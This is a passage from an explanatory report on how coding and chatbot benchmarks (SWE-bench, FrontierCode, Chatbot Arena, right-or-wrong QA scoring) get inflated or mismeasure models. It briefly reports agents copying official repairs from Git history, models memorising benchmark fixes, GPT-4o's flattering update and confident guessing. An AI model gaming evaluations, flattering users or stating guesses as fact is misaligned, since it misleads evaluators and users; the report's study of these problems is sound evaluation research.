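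OpenAI's researchers selected 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and had at least six engineers examine each one. They reported in February 2026 that 59.4 per cent of these tasks had serious flaws in their tests or description. In 35.5 per cent of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that the description didn't state, as in the pylint case. In another 18.8 per cent, they checked functions that the description didn't mention, as in the sympy case.

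The 59.4 per cent applies only to the audited tasks, which a strong model had found hard and where unfair tests would be more common. It amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16 per cent of the benchmark's 500. That is a minimum, because nobody audited the rest, but it is still well above the 5 to 10 per cent that Epoch AI had estimated earlier.

OpenAI also chose tasks that a model had failed, so it was looking mainly for errors that made models seem worse than they are. Such an audit provides little evidence about bad solutions that pass.

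OpenAI did find reason to distrust the passes, because GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one task, from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the issue did not ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled that Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1. A flawed test can reward contamination, because a model that has memorized the official repair can supply the expected name, while a model that works out its own repair will probably fail.

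To see how far the problem extended, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to elicit details from the other model, while a judge model rated how much new information appeared. All three models could reproduce official fixes or details of the task descriptions. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a code comment word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix after seeing only the task's identification number.

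OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores and advised other developers to use SWE-bench Pro. Anthropic kept using Verified. According to *SWE Atlas* (2026), a paper introducing a rival coding test, Anthropic screened Verified and Pro when it released Opus 4.7 and excluded problems that showed signs of memorisation from its headline scores.

### How many points was memory worth?

A model may remember a repair that it could also have worked out, so the number of remembered tasks does not show how much memory inflates scores. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, tried to measure this inflation by disguising the projects. They kept the faults but reworded the issues, renamed files and functions, reordered the definitions within files, and rewrote code near the fault without changing its behavior. Django's `QuerySet`, for example, might become `LedgerSuite`.

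All four models tested did worse on the disguised tasks, by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. GPT-5.4-mini's score fell from 46.8 to 35.6 per cent. Most of the drop came from the new names, and rewording the issues made almost no difference.

To check whether odd names make any code harder to follow, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 newer tasks, written after GPT-5.4-mini's release. The model solved 17.27 per cent of them with or without the disguise. That supports their reading, but 17.27 per cent is only 19 tasks. If the disguise had lowered the score by the same proportion as on Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer, so the comparison could easily miss a real effect.

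Some of the score lost to the disguise may have reflected useful knowledge rather than inflation. In one Django task, an agent took 37 steps in the original code and 217 in the disguised version, and arrived at the same repair. A person who had worked with Django for years would also find the right file sooner in the original, and this knowledge is useful to anyone who wants help with Django. But for a company whose private code no model has seen, the disguised score is probably the better guide.

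Models could solve some tasks without memorization or much skill because the issue or its comments already contained the solution. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), a paper on detecting contamination, cites a manual check by Aleithan and colleagues, who found that this was true for about a third of successful patches.

### The same fault in SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro, from the company Scale AI, has longer tasks and a public set of 731 tasks in four programming languages. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a research and advocacy group, adopted it for its public dashboard because models were approaching the ceiling of older tests, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. OpenAI had a further reason, since its contamination probe found fewer and milder cases in Pro. The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months.

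Some of these gains may come from changes to the agent program, through which a model reads files and runs commands, rather than from better models. In tests by CAIS, GPT-5.4-mini scored 38.3 per cent with a plain command line and 50.7 per cent with OpenAI's Codex software. Epoch AI reports that scores on Verified improved significantly when it upgraded its set-up in February 2026.

Agents had also found a way to copy the official repair. These projects store their code in Git, which can keep later versions, including the repaired one, alongside the old one, and an agent with a command line can look it up. CAIS hid this history and blocked access to GitHub, but warned that a stronger model might find another way. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the analytics firm Artificial Analysis dropped Pro from its coding index in mid-June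 2026 because of this copying and replaced it with a test called DeepSWE. GPT-5.5, running in Codex, rose from 65 to 76 points on the index and overtook Opus 4.8, although neither model had changed.

In July OpenAI published its own audit of Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher then examined them and judged 200 broken, or 27.4 per cent of the benchmark. Software engineers, five per task, reviewed the same tasks and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. The Decoder gives an example from the OpenLibrary project in which the description specified one space but the hidden test required two.

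This time the audit covered both faults that let bad repairs pass and faults that make good ones fail. For 9.4 per cent of the benchmark's tasks, the engineers most often chose "low-coverage tests", which let incomplete repairs pass, as the main problem. About a quarter of all tasks had some other main fault, such as overly strict tests or misleading instructions. If those tasks had all been impossible, no model could have scored much above 75 per cent. The top score was 80.3 per cent, so models were passing some of them, whether by guessing the maintainers' habits, remembering the repair or copying it.

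OpenAI withdrew its recommendation and this time named no replacement. It asked for new benchmarks that experienced developers would write specifically to test models.

The move from Verified to Pro brought new projects, more languages and harder tasks. But Pro still defined a good solution as one that passed the tests in the project's history. Those tests were still written to check one particular repair, so the faults of the pylint and sympy tasks recurred.

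### Training in the image of the test

Meanwhile, other researchers had begun turning SWE-bench's format into training material. *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (2024) introduced 2,438 tasks built "in close alignment with SWE-Bench", but from different projects to avoid contamination. *SWE-Factory* (2025) offered a single automated pipeline for making both training data and benchmarks. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, February 2026) presented 100,000 tasks. Training a model on solutions to them nearly tripled its score on Verified, to 64 per cent.

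The largest collection came from Alibaba's Qwen team. *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes 807,693 training tasks made from GitHub pull requests, more than 300 times as many as in SWE-Gym. The team applied the method to its model Qwen3-Max-Thinking and reported that it scored 75.3 per cent on Verified. This is direct evidence that a commercial developer made SWE-bench-type tasks a training target.

It is harder to say whether such training makes a model a better programmer. Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) provide the most favourable evidence in *daVinci-Env*. They spent about $1.47 million building 45,320 tasks and collecting good solutions to some of them, and they removed any task that was also in Verified. A model with 32 billion parameters, trained on the solutions, scored 62.4 per cent on Verified. It also improved on quite different tests, rising from 61 to 91 per cent on HumanEval, which asks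 for short, self-contained functions, and from 58 to 66 per cent on a set of competition-style mathematics problems.

These gains went far beyond SWE-bench, so the model itself had changed, but it is less clear why. The solutions it trained on came from a stronger model, GLM-4.7, and it may have learned general habits of reasoning from them that have little to do with repairing software. A fairer comparison would be to train a second copy of the model on GLM-4.7's solutions to unrelated problems.

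In *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments*, Zhu, Gandhi and Neubig (2025) found narrower effects. They compared versions of the same 32-billion-parameter coding model trained on different collections: SWE-Gym, the similarly formatted R2E-Gym and SWE-smith, and their own more varied mixture. Besides Verified, they used SWT-Bench, where the model must write a test that exposes a reported fault, and Commit-0, where it must build a software library from scratch.

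| Training material | Verified (%) | SWT-Bench (%) | Commit-0 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 7.0 | 9.4 | 6.6 |
| SWE-Gym | 20.6 | 3.3 | 7.2 |
| R2E-Gym | 34.4 | 3.3 | 9.5 |
| SWE-smith | 40.2 | 13.8 | 7.5 |
| The authors' mixture | 31.2 | 18.1 | 10.4 |

SWE-Gym and R2E-Gym made the model far better at repairing faults but worse at writing tests that expose them. SWE-bench does not grade the tests a model writes, so a developer who checked only SWE-bench Verified would have missed the decline. SWE-smith improved all three scores, which counts against any general rule that training on repairs damages other skills. Zhu and colleagues were also promoting a method of their own.

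The two studies are compatible, because Fu and colleagues did not report results on SWT-Bench. A model could get better at writing code in general and still get worse at a part of the job that its training never rewarded.

### Would a maintainer accept the code?

In real projects, a repair has to satisfy a maintainer as well as the tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the projects in Verified to review 296 patches (proposed code changes) written by five AI models. For comparison, they also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before. The maintainers did not know who or what had written each patch, and METR asked them to ignore the absence of new tests.

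The maintainers accepted only 68 per cent of those human patches, which shows how much such decisions vary. METR therefore scaled its results so that a model with a 34 per cent acceptance rate would score 50. Even then, maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the AI patches that passed the automatic tests, and the models scored on average 24 points lower with maintainers than with the grading program. Some rejected patches were clumsy or ignored the project's style, while others broke other code or failed to fix the fault.

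METR warns against reading this as a limit on what the models can do. Each model had one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get comments and revise. Better instructions might have prevented many of the rejections. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is also more than a year old.

A gap between test results and maintainers' judgments could exist even if nobody aimed at the tests, because tests check less than a maintainer does. If developers were gaining points in ways that maintainers do not value, the gap should widen over time. In METR's figures, the maintainers' score rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the automatic one, which is some evidence of widening. But when METR kept only the models that had been the best at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1, so the true difference could well be zero.

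METR adds that maintainers' standards may shift as AI agents write and review more of the code. If maintainers came to accept whatever agents usually produce, the gap would close without any improvement in the code, because the meaning of "good enough to merge" would have changed. The study did not measure this shift.

So far there is little sign of a deep redefinition. OpenAI used SWE-bench Verified in its safety policy as well as its publicity. But when engineers' judgments of what counted as a correct repair conflicted with the test results, OpenAI accepted the engineers' judgments and stopped using the tests.

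### FrontierCode and the maintainers' criteria

In June 2026 Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, released a benchmark that addresses METR's question directly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 maintainers wrote tasks for their own projects, spending over 40 hours on each task, and decided what should count as "mergeable" in those projects. Each task has a list of criteria. A solution must meet the criteria marked as blockers to score anything. The others, such as readability, add to the score according to their weight.

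Several of the grading methods address known weaknesses of SWE-bench. If a solution uses a different function name from the official repair, a language model can adapt the tests to fit, which should prevent another pylint case. The model under test must also write its own tests, and the grader runs these on the old code to confirm that they fail. Another check penalises changes to files unrelated to the task.

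In one task, the model must write a function that prints warnings and use it throughout a program. Claude Opus 4.8 repeatedly sent the first line of a long warning through the new function and printed the remaining lines directly. The user sees the same text either way, so the code would pass an ordinary test of its behaviour. But it fails the maintainer's criteria, because anyone who later changed where the function sends its warnings would split the message in two.

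Another maintainer might have let this through, and such differences appear to be common, given the 68 per cent in METR's study. Cognition tries to make the criteria less arbitrary by having each author test them with a lazy solution that ought to fail and an unusual one that ought to pass, then correct them if either gets the wrong result. By Lu and colleagues' own analysis, FrontierCode misjudges solutions 81 per cent less often than SWE-bench Pro.

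Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) followed in October. Compared with the previous version, 1.1, it draws on 55 per cent more projects and has 43 per cent more blockers, and its official solutions change 89 per cent more lines of code. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. If an issue reports a fault in one place and the same fault exists in neighbouring code, the model should find and repair both. The best model at launch, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5 per cent, compared with 54.6 on version 1.1.

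The main renegotiation took place in the first FrontierCode, which replaced "passes the tests" with "a maintainer would merge it". Maintainers helped decide what that meant. Cognition says version 2.0 largely keeps this method, so it is mostly a renewal with stricter criteria. Even the first renegotiation was limited, because it didn't include the people who use the software or the programmers who have to work alongside coding agents. Cognition's researchers also did the final review of every task.

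Cognition also has a product to sell. In September, Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) opened with the new model's score of 50.0 per cent on FrontierCode 1.1, which ranked third among the eight models that the company later compared on versions 1.1 and 2.0. On version 2.0, SWE-2 scored 23.9 per cent and ranked sixth. Readers might naturally suspect that Cognition had trained the model towards its own test.

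The figures don't support that suspicion. Cognition made SWE-2 by further training an existing model, Kimi K3. SWE-2 led Kimi K3 by 5.8 points on version 1.1 and by 6.2 on version 2.0, so the gain from Cognition's training carried over to the new tasks. Kimi K3 and other models below the top two also fell steeply, probably because the larger tasks were harder for them.

Cognition keeps the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't examine them and mistakes are harder to find. Epoch AI's entry on the earlier version, *FrontierCode 1.1*, carries the label "Not enough info". OpenAI could audit Verified and the public part of Pro, and show readers the broken tasks, because anyone could look at those tasks.

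### The benchmark or the market?

AI companies sell coding tools, so they would have wanted better ones even without SWE-bench. On this view, the benchmark only measured an improvement that customers were paying for.

Some evidence fits this well. METR's maintainers found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality, which Verified's grading program cannot detect. Anthropic must have had another reason to improve code quality, or the improvement was a by-product of broader progress. Cognition's users had complained that its previous model, SWE-1.7, explored too much and overthought simple tasks. Its successor, SWE-2, makes its first real edit after a median of 18 steps at its medium setting, compared with 48 for SWE-1.7.

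But demand for coding tools does not explain why so much of the training consisted of repairing GitHub issues until hidden tests pass. Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which professional developers spent only 15 per cent of their time writing code, so early training collections based on the needs of paying programmers would probably have included more test-writing, design and review. The focus on repairing issues can be traced to SWE-bench, which SWE-Gym's makers said they were following and which Fu and colleagues credit with pioneering this kind of task.

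Developers may have trained models on GitHub pull requests as much for convenience as because of SWE-bench. Training by reward needs an inexpensive, automatic way to tell success from failure, and GitHub holds millions of pull requests, many with tests attached. Engineers might have used those tests even without SWE-bench. Published sources are not enough to determine whether they would have, particularly at the largest companies, which disclose little about their training data.

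A single training formula can reflect both influences. Cognition trained SWE-2 with the reward *R* = *S* − *λC*, where *S* is 1 if an attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails, *C* is the cost of the attempt, and *λ* sets how much that cost matters at a given level of effort. Cognition included the cost term to reflect what its users pay. *S* is pass or fail, as in SWE-bench, so apart from a low price, the reward reflects what customers might want from the code only if the check for success tests for it.

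## Chatbot Arena: ranking models by user votes

The maintainers who wrote FrontierCode's tasks had to decide in advance what a good solution should contain. Chatbot Arena, a website that began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, leaves that decision to its visitors. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. According to the site, only votes cast while the models are anonymous count. The organisers later renamed it LMArena, and then Arena.

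Voting avoids two weaknesses of SWE-bench because it has no answer key to memorise and no hidden test that might reject a correct answer. But a vote records only which answer a user preferred, and developers can optimise models for that too.

### How votes become a score

A simple count of wins would favour models that happened to meet weak opponents. The Arena therefore uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952. It gives every model a score, and the difference between two scores predicts how people will vote. If model A leads model B by *d* points, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

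1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

For a lead of 100 points, 10^(−0.25) is about 0.56, so A should win 1/1.56, or 64 per cent, of the votes. The Arena's software finds the scores that make all the recorded votes most probable, which lets it compare models that have never been paired. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C about 76 per cent of the time.

Leads that large do occur. In June 2026 Arena (2026) listed OpenAI's best image generator at 1384 points and Reve's, in second place, at 1280. Scores elsewhere are much closer together. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top model won only 58 per cent of votes against the model in twentieth place, which is a lead of about 56 points, or roughly three points per place.

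The margins of error are often wider than that. Reve's score, based on 3,455 votes, had a margin of 11 points either way, and OpenAI's, based on 44,141 votes, had a margin of 6. When scores are close, an error of this size can move a model several places.

People outside AI research rely on the ranking anyway. The bank MUFG's briefing *Global AI LM Rankings in July 2026* (2026) uses it to describe the competition between AI companies, but warns that the gap between first and tenth place is often statistically insignificant. A small betting market listed by Struct paid out according to which company's model led the Arena's text ranking at the end of July 2026.

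### The two versions of Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, a family of models that anyone could download, and announced that one of them, Maverick, had come second on the Arena. Visitors had voted on a special version of Maverick. In a statement that Willison (2025) quotes, the organisers said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". They published more than 2,000 of its battles and added the downloadable version to the site. TechCrunch reported at the time that the downloadable version ranked about 32nd.

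This is good evidence of system change, because the model Meta had tuned towards the Arena's criterion behaved differently from the ordinary one. Voters preferred the special version, so its score was not necessarily inflated, but readers mistakenly took the score to describe a model they could use.

### Private tests and lucky scores

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) published *The Leaderboard Illusion*, an audit of the whole site. They analysed 2 million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the Arena, and they began the study after noticing that the site seemed to show visitors one of those models unusually rarely.

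The Arena let developers test unreleased models under code names and see the results privately. The public ranking showed only models that developers later released. Singh and colleagues collected about 5,800 random battles from early 2025 and traced the code-named models to their makers. They found ten from Google, none from universities, and 27 from Meta, which tested them in March in the run-up to Llama 4.

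When a developer tests many versions of a model on the Arena and uses the scores to choose which one to publish, the published score is partly luck. If a developer submits ten equally good models, and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the highest score will on average be too high by 1.54 standard errors, or about 15 points. At three points per place, that raises the model about five places. Two submissions would inflate the highest score by about 6 points, and 27 would inflate it by about 20.

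To test this on the real site, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of Cohere's Aya Vision 8B. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models between them. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* objected that the margins of error overlapped, so the gap was ordinary statistical noise. The objection is correct, because margins of about 20 points imply standard errors of about 10, and two identical models would then differ by 17 points or more roughly a quarter of the time. But a developer who can publish the higher score and withdraw the lower one benefits from this noise.

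The two sides disagreed far more about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues reported in their summary that testing ten variants raised the best score by about 100 points in a simulation, but in their detailed discussion they gave about 50 points for 20 variants. The organisers replied that the simulation only drew random numbers from a bell curve whose width Singh and colleagues had chosen. In the organisers' own simulation, which started from real Arena data, 50 variants with 3,000 votes each produced a gain of only about 11 points.

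The organisers' figure is plausible. The best of 50 equal models should score about 2.25 standard errors too high, and with 3,000 votes a standard error is about 5 or 6 points, judging by the margin on Reve's score. For picking the best of ten variants to add 100 points, the variants' scores would need a standard deviation of 65 points. Voting noise is much smaller than that, so most of the gain would have to come from real differences between the variants.

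The main dispute is whether real differences between the versions a company tests should count. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note of the organisers' objections, treats these differences as harmless because helping developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. The Decoder reported that the critics thought it unrealistic to simulate identical models, because the versions a company tests often differ in ability. Cohere's second trial used two different versions of Aya Vision 32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

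Both effects can operate at once. If the true scores of the ten variants also vary, with a standard deviation of 10 points, the apparent winner would score about 22 points above the average variant. About 11 of those points would be real and 11 would be due to luck. Even the real gain is only in what Arena voters like, so if they like the wrong things, a developer who chooses a model by its Arena score will get more of those things.

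Singh and colleagues showed that Meta had the opportunity to select, and that selection can raise a score. They could not see the private scores, so nobody outside Meta and the Arena knows how much selection raised Llama 4's score.

### Near-copies and related variants

The organisers argued that the effect of luck disappears as new people vote. If a model enters the ranking with 2,000 lucky votes that put it 15 points too high, another 2,000 votes will roughly halve the error, and discarding the early votes would remove it. Hays and colleagues agree that developers cannot benefit from luck in private tests if the public score uses only fresh votes.

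Companies can also gain rank without secrecy, by releasing several nearly identical models and keeping whatever rank the luckiest one gets. Hays and colleagues simulated this with the Arena's scores from January 2026, and a single extra copy moved some models up seven places or more. They propose that each company rank its own models in advance, and that no model be allowed to score higher than one its maker placed above it. If a company lists copy A above copy B, a lucky result for B doesn't help, because B's score can't exceed A's. An honest ranking would also make the overall results more accurate. A company might still misreport its order, for instance to protect a model that has a good chance of leading the table of open models.

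Variants of one model are usually alike, so testing many of them helps a developer less than testing the same number of independent models. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculate that the 27 Meta variants, for example, would give a developer about as many chances of a lucky win as 5 to 19 independent models, depending on how closely the variants' scores move together. Statisticians often accept a lead as real if it exceeds about 1.6 standard errors, but with that much hidden selection it would have to exceed about 2.3 to 2.8.

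Yang and Chen mainly studied the Open LLM Leaderboard, which scores models on fixed sets of questions. Related models tend to miss the same questions there, while on the Arena each variant gets its own visitors and prompts. Variants' chance errors are therefore probably less alike on the Arena, which would make extra variants more useful to a developer. Their audit also found that 391 of 394 leads by one model over the next on the Open LLM Leaderboard were too small to be statistically convincing even without hidden selection, which leaves only three that hidden selection could cast doubt on.

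### Training on Arena conversations

Private testing also gives developers data. Companies that run their own models see every prompt that Arena visitors send to those models, and the Arena showed some companies' models much more often than others'. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2 per cent of the Arena's data and OpenAI 20.4 per cent, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, shared 29.7 per cent. Old prompts are useful for training because visitors repeat them. In January, visitors sent 7.3 per cent of the prompts from December 2024 again, word for word.

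To test the effect of such data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training data that came from Arena battles. GPT-4o then judged their answers against those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the Arena.

| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---|---|---|
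| None | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30 per cent | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70 per cent | 49.9 | 65.9 |

This experiment concerns training, whereas the counts of private variants and the trials with Aya Vision concern selection. It is strong evidence that the system itself changed, because the three copies differed only in their training data. Training on Arena data made the model write answers that GPT-4o preferred on Arena-style prompts.

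But no human voted, as the organisers pointed out, so the result does not establish that the model would have risen in the Arena's own ranking. Singh and colleagues defend the test by citing a 98.6 per cent correlation between ArenaHard results and human votes on the Arena. However, a correlation across existing models may weaken once developers train on Arena data, which is the situation the experiment was meant to examine. The flat MMLU scores do not rule out a real improvement, because a model can become more helpful in conversation without knowing more answers to multiple-choice questions. To find out, people who don't use the Arena would have to compare the three copies on their own tasks. The experiment also shows only what a company could gain from Arena data, and gives no evidence that any particular company trained on it.

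Arena has since supplied some of the missing evidence about live votes. In October 2026 it announced that it had trained FLUX.2-dev, an open image generator, using 5 million Arena votes and rewards for meeting explicit criteria. Human voters preferred the result, and the model rose to second place in the live ranking of image generators. The explicit criteria may explain part of the rise, however, and the finding may not apply to text models.

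### What the organisers answered, and what they changed

The organisers denied favouring large companies. They said that any developer could submit as many private variants as the site had capacity for, and that large companies submitted more because they built more. They also said that since January 2025 they had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere itself, including image-reading models, two or three times as many as for OpenAI or xAI.

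Singh and colleagues had also called private testing an "unstated policy". But LMSYS (2024), the research group that then ran the site, had announced in March 2024 that developers could test unreleased models anonymously and receive the results privately. The organisers were right that private testing was no secret. Still, they now promised to state explicitly that every developer could test several variants, which suggests the existing rules had not made this clear.

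The two sides also disagreed because they sorted models differently. The organisers complained that the critics put open models at 8.8 per cent of the Arena, and said the true share was 40.9 per cent. Singh and colleagues had counted fully open-source models (8.9 per cent of the data) separately from models that publish only their weights (29.7 per cent). The two groups together make up 38.6 per cent, close to the organisers' figure. The organisers also acknowledged that they showed the best models more often, which they said made the site more pleasant to use.

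Singh and colleagues found that 205 of the 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in battles, while the site's code listed only 47 as retired. Their disappearance can distort the ranking because the prompts change over time. Russian prompts, for instance, grew from 1 per cent of the total in April 2023 to 15.7 per cent in December 2024. A model that left in 2023 keeps a score based on that year's prompts. The organisers said less about this problem, but promised to mark retired models clearly.

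Arena changed its rules. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, the score calculation has given less weight since July 2025 to battles between models that appear often. In September 2025, Arena began labeling the scores of anonymously tested models "preliminary" until enough people had voted on the models after release. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), which sets out Arena's rules as of April 2026, also addresses the Llama 4 problem by requiring developers who want a score just before release to confirm in writing that the public model will be identical. Arena removes the model if it turns out to differ.

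Singh and colleagues had asked the site to publish every private result and to cap the number of variants a company can test at once, perhaps at three. The 2026 rules include neither measure. They also don't specify how many fresh votes are "enough" or commit Arena to dropping the early ones. Careful readers can tell from the label that a score may be too high, but companies can still choose among privately tested variants.

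### Length, layout and flattery

None of these rules affects what voters reward. Surge AI, a company that sells human judgements to AI developers, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52 per cent of them. Its staff concluded that voters reward answers that look impressive. They cite the Arena version of Llama 4, which responded to a question about the time with bullet points, bold text and emojis but never answered it. The 52 per cent is not an error rate, because the reviewers' judgements also reflect their own taste, and Surge AI has a commercial interest in showing that amateur votes are poor.

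The organisers had found the same tendency in their own data. In August 2024 they introduced an adjustment called style control, which accounts for an answer's length and its use of headings, lists and bold text. They add terms for these features to the Bradley–Terry model and estimate from the votes how much each one helps. Length had the largest effect. If one of two equally good models wins 55 per cent of votes only because its answers are longer, it leads by 35 points before the adjustment. The adjustment attributes those points to length, so the models tie.

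By 2025 the style adjustment was the default for text. Arena left it out of its search ranking that August, after noticing that style affected votes differently there. When Arena began counting votes from ordinary chats in May 2026, it found that people favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model they had just been talking to. It used the same technique to correct for these biases, adding a term for each.

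Style control changes the criterion as well as the arithmetic, because the organisers decided that layout should not count. That decision is debatable, since a longer answer sometimes wins because it contains more of what the person needed, and the adjustment treats useful length and padding alike. It also corrects only for features that somebody has thought to measure, so a developer can still win votes by making a model charming.

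OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when it updated GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model had become flattering and agreed with almost anything. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May, OpenAI said it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believed that this and several other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had kept flattery in check. Because OpenAI made these changes together, its account cannot show how much the ratings contributed.

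OpenAI also reported that the update did well in automatic tests and in trials with a small share of users, but that some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. The company trusted the test and trial results over the testers' judgement and released the update. It later called the release a mistake and said it would treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a launch.

In July 2026 Arena began checking answers for accuracy. Its software picks out factual claims from a sample of battles, and AI agents search the web to estimate how likely each claim is to be true. After checking more than 2 million claims, Arena found only a weak link between the accuracy of a model's answers and their popularity. Most of the top models lose points as accuracy gets more weight. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's Ernie 5.1 drop heavily, while OpenAI's GPT models rise or hold steady.

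Nearly every company's newer models are more popular with voters than its older ones, but by Arena's measure only OpenAI's have also become steadily more accurate. If "better" includes "more often right", part of this rise in popularity is score inflation. The inflation need not come from companies targeting the Arena, since they have their own reasons to please users. Readers can now choose a ranking in which accuracy counts for 25 per cent, but when Arena introduced this option, the standard table still ranked models by votes.

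### A judge trained on the votes

Arena also sells evaluations. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026) reports that Arena's revenue reached an annual rate of $100 million in June 2026, eight months after those sales began. Arena says it has a monthly audience of more than 10 million people.

According to its *Product Changelog*, Arena launched AutoEval that July, a service in which a model trained on past votes predicts how people would vote on a new model. This takes less than an hour, and the site labels the predicted scores until human votes replace them. Arena reports that, for models released after AutoEval's training data ended, its ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the human ranking, and that it picked the better of two models more than 90 per cent of the time when they were over 10 points apart.

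Arena recommends AutoEval for choosing the most promising models from a large pool before testing them on people. Selection would then take far fewer human votes than it did for Meta in 2025, when every variant needed its own. It would also add another source of error, because the predictor will sometimes overrate a kind of answer that people don't prefer, and a developer who screens hundreds of variants will tend to pick the ones it overrates. The 0.98 correlation is limited evidence against this problem, since it comes from models that nobody had yet chosen with AutoEval. Fresh human votes would expose such a mistake only if it concerned something that voters notice, so a factual error that people overlook would pass both the predictor and the vote.

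## Right-or-wrong scoring and the habit of guessing

A test with an answer key catches factual errors that Arena's voters overlook. But most such tests give zero to both a wrong answer and "I don't know", so a model loses nothing by guessing. In September 2025, three researchers at OpenAI and one at Georgia Tech argued that this scoring rule helps explain why language models state falsehoods so confidently.

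In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model, for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in the autumn. Researchers call a plausible falsehood of this kind a hallucination.

### Why a guess always pays

Under right-or-wrong scoring, a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else earns 0. A model with probability *p* of being right earns *p* points on average if it answers and nothing if it says "I don't know", so answering is better whenever *p* is above zero. A model that guesses at 1,000 unknown birthdays will gain about three points and make about 997 false statements. Kalai and colleagues give a general proof, which they call trivial, that abstaining is never the best response under this kind of grading, whatever the model's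 beliefs about the answer.

Their remedy is to subtract points for errors. The test-maker picks a confidence threshold *t*, and a wrong answer then costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points, while "I don't know" still earns 0. The average score for answering becomes

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

Multiplying this by (1 − *t*) leaves *p* − *t*, so answering pays only when *p* is greater than *t*.

With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. A model with a 30 per cent chance of being right would average 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points by answering, so it should say "I don't know". With an 80 per cent chance it would average 0.2 points, so it should answer. The 2025 paper misprints the penalty as 2. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the revised version for *Nature*, gives the correct figure.

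Examiners have long taken marks off for wrong answers, as the American SAT once did. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, a format they call an open rubric. How much an error matters depends on the use. A made-up weight limit for a lift, for example, does more harm than a made-up acronym. If the question states the penalty, the same model can guess when wrong answers lose no marks and hold back when they lose many, whereas a hidden penalty gives it no basis for choosing between the two.

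### Ten benchmarks and two models

Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four prominent leaderboards to see how common right-or-wrong scoring was. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". One of them, SWE-bench, scores a broken repair the same as an admission that the model couldn't find a working one. The exception was WildBench, which grades answers to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to an answer that doesn't help and 5 or 6 to a fair answer with factual errors, so a hallucination could still score higher than an honest refusal.

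Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and other tests reward models for not guessing. In BBQ, the test of social stereotypes, the correct answer to many questions is that nobody can tell from the information given. But the ten include several that Google and OpenAI quote when they release models, so they are probably fairly representative of the scores developers care about.

OpenAI's post about the research, *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, to show what accuracy can hide. In 2026, Kalai and colleagues ran both models on SimpleQA again, first normally and then with an instruction to guess if unsure.

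| Model and test | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, 2025 post | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| o4-mini, 2025 post | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini, rerun | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| o4-mini, rerun | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |

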